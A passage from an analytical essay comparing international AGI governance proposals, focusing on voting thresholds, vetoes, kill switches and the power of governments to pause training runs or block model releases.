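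The Multi-Sovereign strategy blocks deployment for a different reason. With equal votes, four of nine members have 44%, above the illustrative 30% needed to use the off-switches. But *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* also allows for a threshold above 50%. The same four members could not then use them, so the outcome depends on the threshold, which the paper does not fix.

At CFG's laboratory, the outcome would depend on who made the decision and which voting rule applied. If the directors didn't consider the release "significant", they could approve it themselves. If the governments treated it as a strategic decision and two thirds of the founders had to agree, the four objectors would block it. If it needed only a weighted supermajority, the result would depend on the largest contributor's share of the votes.

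Suppose that share is *L*, the other eight members have equal shares, and the threshold is two thirds. With four of the others on its side, the largest contributor has

*L* + (1 − *L*)/2 = (1 + *L*)/2

of the votes. This reaches two thirds when *L* is at least one third. Under the same rule, a member with more than a third can block any proposal alone. A contributor big enough to win the release dispute with only half of the others would therefore be at or just above the point where it gained a veto. If it paid 40% of the budget, about 77% of the votes would have to follow contributions for this to happen.

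If the safety body had approved the model, the outcome would have changed mainly in MAGIC and in Hastings-Woodhouse's project. If three founders had objected instead of four, the Intelsat for AGI summary would at first have allowed deployment, because six of nine is exactly two thirds. The other detailed voting rules also count governments' objections and give the safety body's advice no formal weight, so under all of these rules an expert warning matters only if it persuades enough governments.

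### Pausing a run for one member

No joint design clearly lets a small member pause a run alone. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, a junior engineer could pause a run for a few hours, a power that most governments in these designs don't clearly have.

A small government's best chance of stopping the run is the kill switch in the Intelsat for AGI summary. New Zealand can stop the run if one leader can use the switch alone. If several must act together, it is only one of eight smaller founders asking the United States to reconsider. The draft treaty has no kill switches, and under the summary only founders would have access to them.

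Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy's 30% threshold, a small member of a nine-member body would need two partners, since three of nine is 33%. That seems a reasonable test of whether a worry is widespread. But it conflicts with the designer's aim of setting the threshold too high for a "handful of actors" to abuse, because three members are enough to meet it. In a body of 100 members, it would take 30.

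In the allied partnership, a small member might know a lot about the run without being able to stop it. Belfield expects a joint project to tell its members when a run will happen, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which data it will use. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to have methods for aborting a run if dangerous abilities appear, but members outside the laboratory may never see the evidence of them.

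The US-China laboratory has no small member. If Beijing asked for a pause and Washington refused, no published rule would settle whether the run continued. Under open global investment, a small government could complain to the managers or the American regulator. It might hold one of Bostrom's cryptographic keys, but withholding its signature wouldn't stop the machines unless the company required every keyholder to sign.

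A short pause need not greatly reduce a project's lead. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* estimates that better algorithms may increase effective compute about tenfold a year on the same hardware. On that estimate, a rival with no new chips would increase its effective compute by a factor of 10^(60/365), or about 1.5, during a 60-day pause. This could matter if the rival were already close, but a project with a year's lead would lose only a modest part of it by pausing to investigate an alarming result.

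A charter could therefore give each member one short pause a year. If all nine founders used seven days each, the project would lose 63 days, or about 17% of the year. The charter could reduce this substantial loss by requiring a second founder's support for any pause longer than two or three days. Small members would at least get time to make their case before the run finished.

### How many objectors it takes

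In the Intelsat for AGI summary, stopping a release is easier than approving it, because four founders can block a release that five support. The United States decides alone on training, so it could begin training a larger model the day after those four blocked a release.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy and Hastings-Woodhouse's project make stopping easier at both stages. MAGIC also makes stopping the default, but only if its unnamed judge applies the standard honestly. *A Narrow Path* doesn't specify the default, so a permanent member's veto could favour either caution or speed. CFG's rules favour caution before a significant step, but not once a run has begun.

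A low threshold for stopping might look like an invitation to gridlock. Whether it is depends on how often governments object to safe models. Suppose that each of the eight founders other than the sponsor has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model and a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous one. If they decide independently:

- When one objection is enough, the founders block 57% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones.
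- When it takes three, they block 4% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones.
- When it takes four, they block 0.5% of safe models and 83% of dangerous ones.
- When it takes five, as under simple majority voting, they block almost no safe models but only 59% of dangerous ones.

On these figures, three or four objectors out of nine is a sensible threshold, and both a universal veto and a simple majority look poor. But the figures are invented, and real governments wouldn't decide independently. They would read the same test reports and talk to one another, and several might follow the United States. They would therefore tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the middle thresholds less reliable than they look. A member with a secret rival project would also object for reasons unrelated to safety.

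The calculation fits deployment better than training. Founders can compare a finished model's test results before a release, but they have less evidence halfway through a training run. It therefore makes sense to let fewer of them call a temporary halt to a run and to require broader support for a long one. None of the joint designs has such a graduated rule for ordinary training decisions. The Multi-Sovereign strategy has a similar rule for punishing violations, with fewer votes needed for mild penalties than for severe ones.

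### Vetoes that nobody wrote down

Suppose the release dispute is reversed, so that the largest member is the only founder against deployment and the other eight want to go ahead. This case shows which designs give the largest member a veto.

The United States wins under both versions of Intelsat for AGI. Even if every other owner could vote, they would have at most 48 votes, well short of two thirds. Neither version mentions an American veto, because a 52% share makes one unnecessary. The United States also wins in the allied partnership, because it makes the decision.

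In CFG's laboratory, the budget formula could give the largest contributor a veto without anyone proposing one. The Multi-Sovereign strategy has a similar hidden risk if votes are allocated by computing power or money, because the United States could then easily hold more than 30% of the votes.

Shareholders, as well as governments, can hold an unstated veto. Under open global investment, Class C shareholders could decide who sits on the company's board, and so stop a project that most investors wanted, or keep one going. By contrast, Bostrom openly describes the US Government's veto as part of the structure. *A Narrow Path* also states the permanent members' vetoes, so other countries know what they are accepting.

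Control of the machines can create another veto, because a host can stop a run on its own territory, though it can't force another country's data centre to continue. The United States could stop runs on the allied partnership's clusters, which would be on American soil, and either host of a joint US-China laboratory could cut the power. Intelsat for AGI divides its computers equally between the United States and the other founders, so each side has only part of this control.

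An unstated veto can favour safety, for example if the United States were the most cautious founder. If a rule instead let either the largest member or a group of smaller members call a short pause, its effect on safety would depend less on who was in office.

### Missing numbers and missing bodies

A missing number is usually easy to supply. CFG could make its weighted supermajority rule usable by stating a percentage and the size of run that counts as "significant". Its researchers spent five months on the blueprint and offer it as "a carefully considered starting point", so a missing threshold is understandable. The Intelsat for AGI treaty needs the founders' count restored and voting shares defined. Negotiators would argue over these details, but they would know which points they had to settle.

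Creating a missing body takes much more work, because somebody has to choose its members, protect them from dismissal, pay them and give them access to the model. MAGIC has the greatest need for such a body, because its whole case for exclusive training depends on stopping when safety is in doubt. Hausenloy and colleagues write that research could expand to general-purpose systems once MAGIC's existing ones are "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but they don't say who would decide this.

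Goldstein and Salib expect their joint laboratory to handle new systems more responsibly "while monitoring for safety", but propose no monitor. This is a serious gap because two governments would share the laboratory, and each might distrust a monitor from the other side. If each country supplied one monitor, the two could disagree and recreate the original deadlock in a more technical form.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy is more complete because it has an executive and a separate group of states with off-switches. It also calls for "designated national authorities" to watch the organisation continuously. It isn't clear whether they could demand documents, order a halt or only report to their governments. This uncertainty matters less than MAGIC's lack of a judge, because the member states would still have the off-switches.

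The proposals for the Frontier AI Collaborative and the Global AGI Agency include almost no rules on votes, vetoes or safety authority. Reading this as a preference for weak safety powers would be misleading. Ho and colleagues were comparing types of institution. A government couldn't adopt their Collaborative as written, but a later designer could add strong safety powers without contradicting them.

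### Different designs, different complaints

Objections to an international project depend on the alternative. Forethought worries that it would be bureaucratic and harder to secure than a US-only project. When comparing it with private companies, Forethought worries about concentrated power and less innovation. Forethought lists lower legitimacy and a smaller chance of including China as its weaknesses relative to a UN-led project.

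Designs in which one government decides draw complaints about domination and exclusion, as the allied partnership and Intelsat for AGI do. However, Ho and colleagues note, in discussing international standards, that smaller groups may need to deal with urgent risks first, but that clubs of aligned countries may find it harder to recruit others later. Urgency is a better reason to let a few founders halt a dangerous run than to let them deploy a model that affects everyone.

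The usual complaint about letting several members block a decision is gridlock. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* cites Syria, which faced no enforcement for its chemical weapons violations after Russia vetoed action in the UN Security Council. That example concerns punishment, however, and a charter could let founders block a release without letting them block a penalty. The Intelsat for AGI summary names deployment as a major decision but not enforcement, so the United States might be able to impose a penalty by simple majority. The draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision too. If negotiators restored the founders' count for enforcement, the same four founders who could stop a dangerous release could also protect a member secretly training a model.

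The same source objects to monopolies on different grounds, arguing that restraining the leading project gives secret or less careful developers time to catch up. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, after three years a hidden project could do with one chip what once took it a thousand. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed compute cap. It applies especially to MAGIC, and also to the Multi-Sovereign strategy whenever members use their off-switches. Concentrating and tracking chips would reduce the danger, but the designer's own evidence about algorithms and distributed training makes hidden projects hard to rule out.

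Equal sharing has another weakness that even a perfect voting rule wouldn't fix. If two countries had equally capable AI, each could still gain an advantage by automating its factories and armed forces faster than the other, so the race would move from building models to using them. The US-China laboratory is most exposed to this problem because its central promise is that both countries will have the same AI. Joint control of deployment might slow the race, but the two governments would first have to share control over each other's economies and armies.

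Critics of open global investment mainly complain about wealth and the power of early owners. One reader of Bostrom's proposal wanted regulators to make the company reinvest most of the money in safety research and reduce existing owners' votes. The reinvestment could pay for much better tests, but it wouldn't change the result of either dispute, because the company's managers could read the results and still deploy the model or continue the run.
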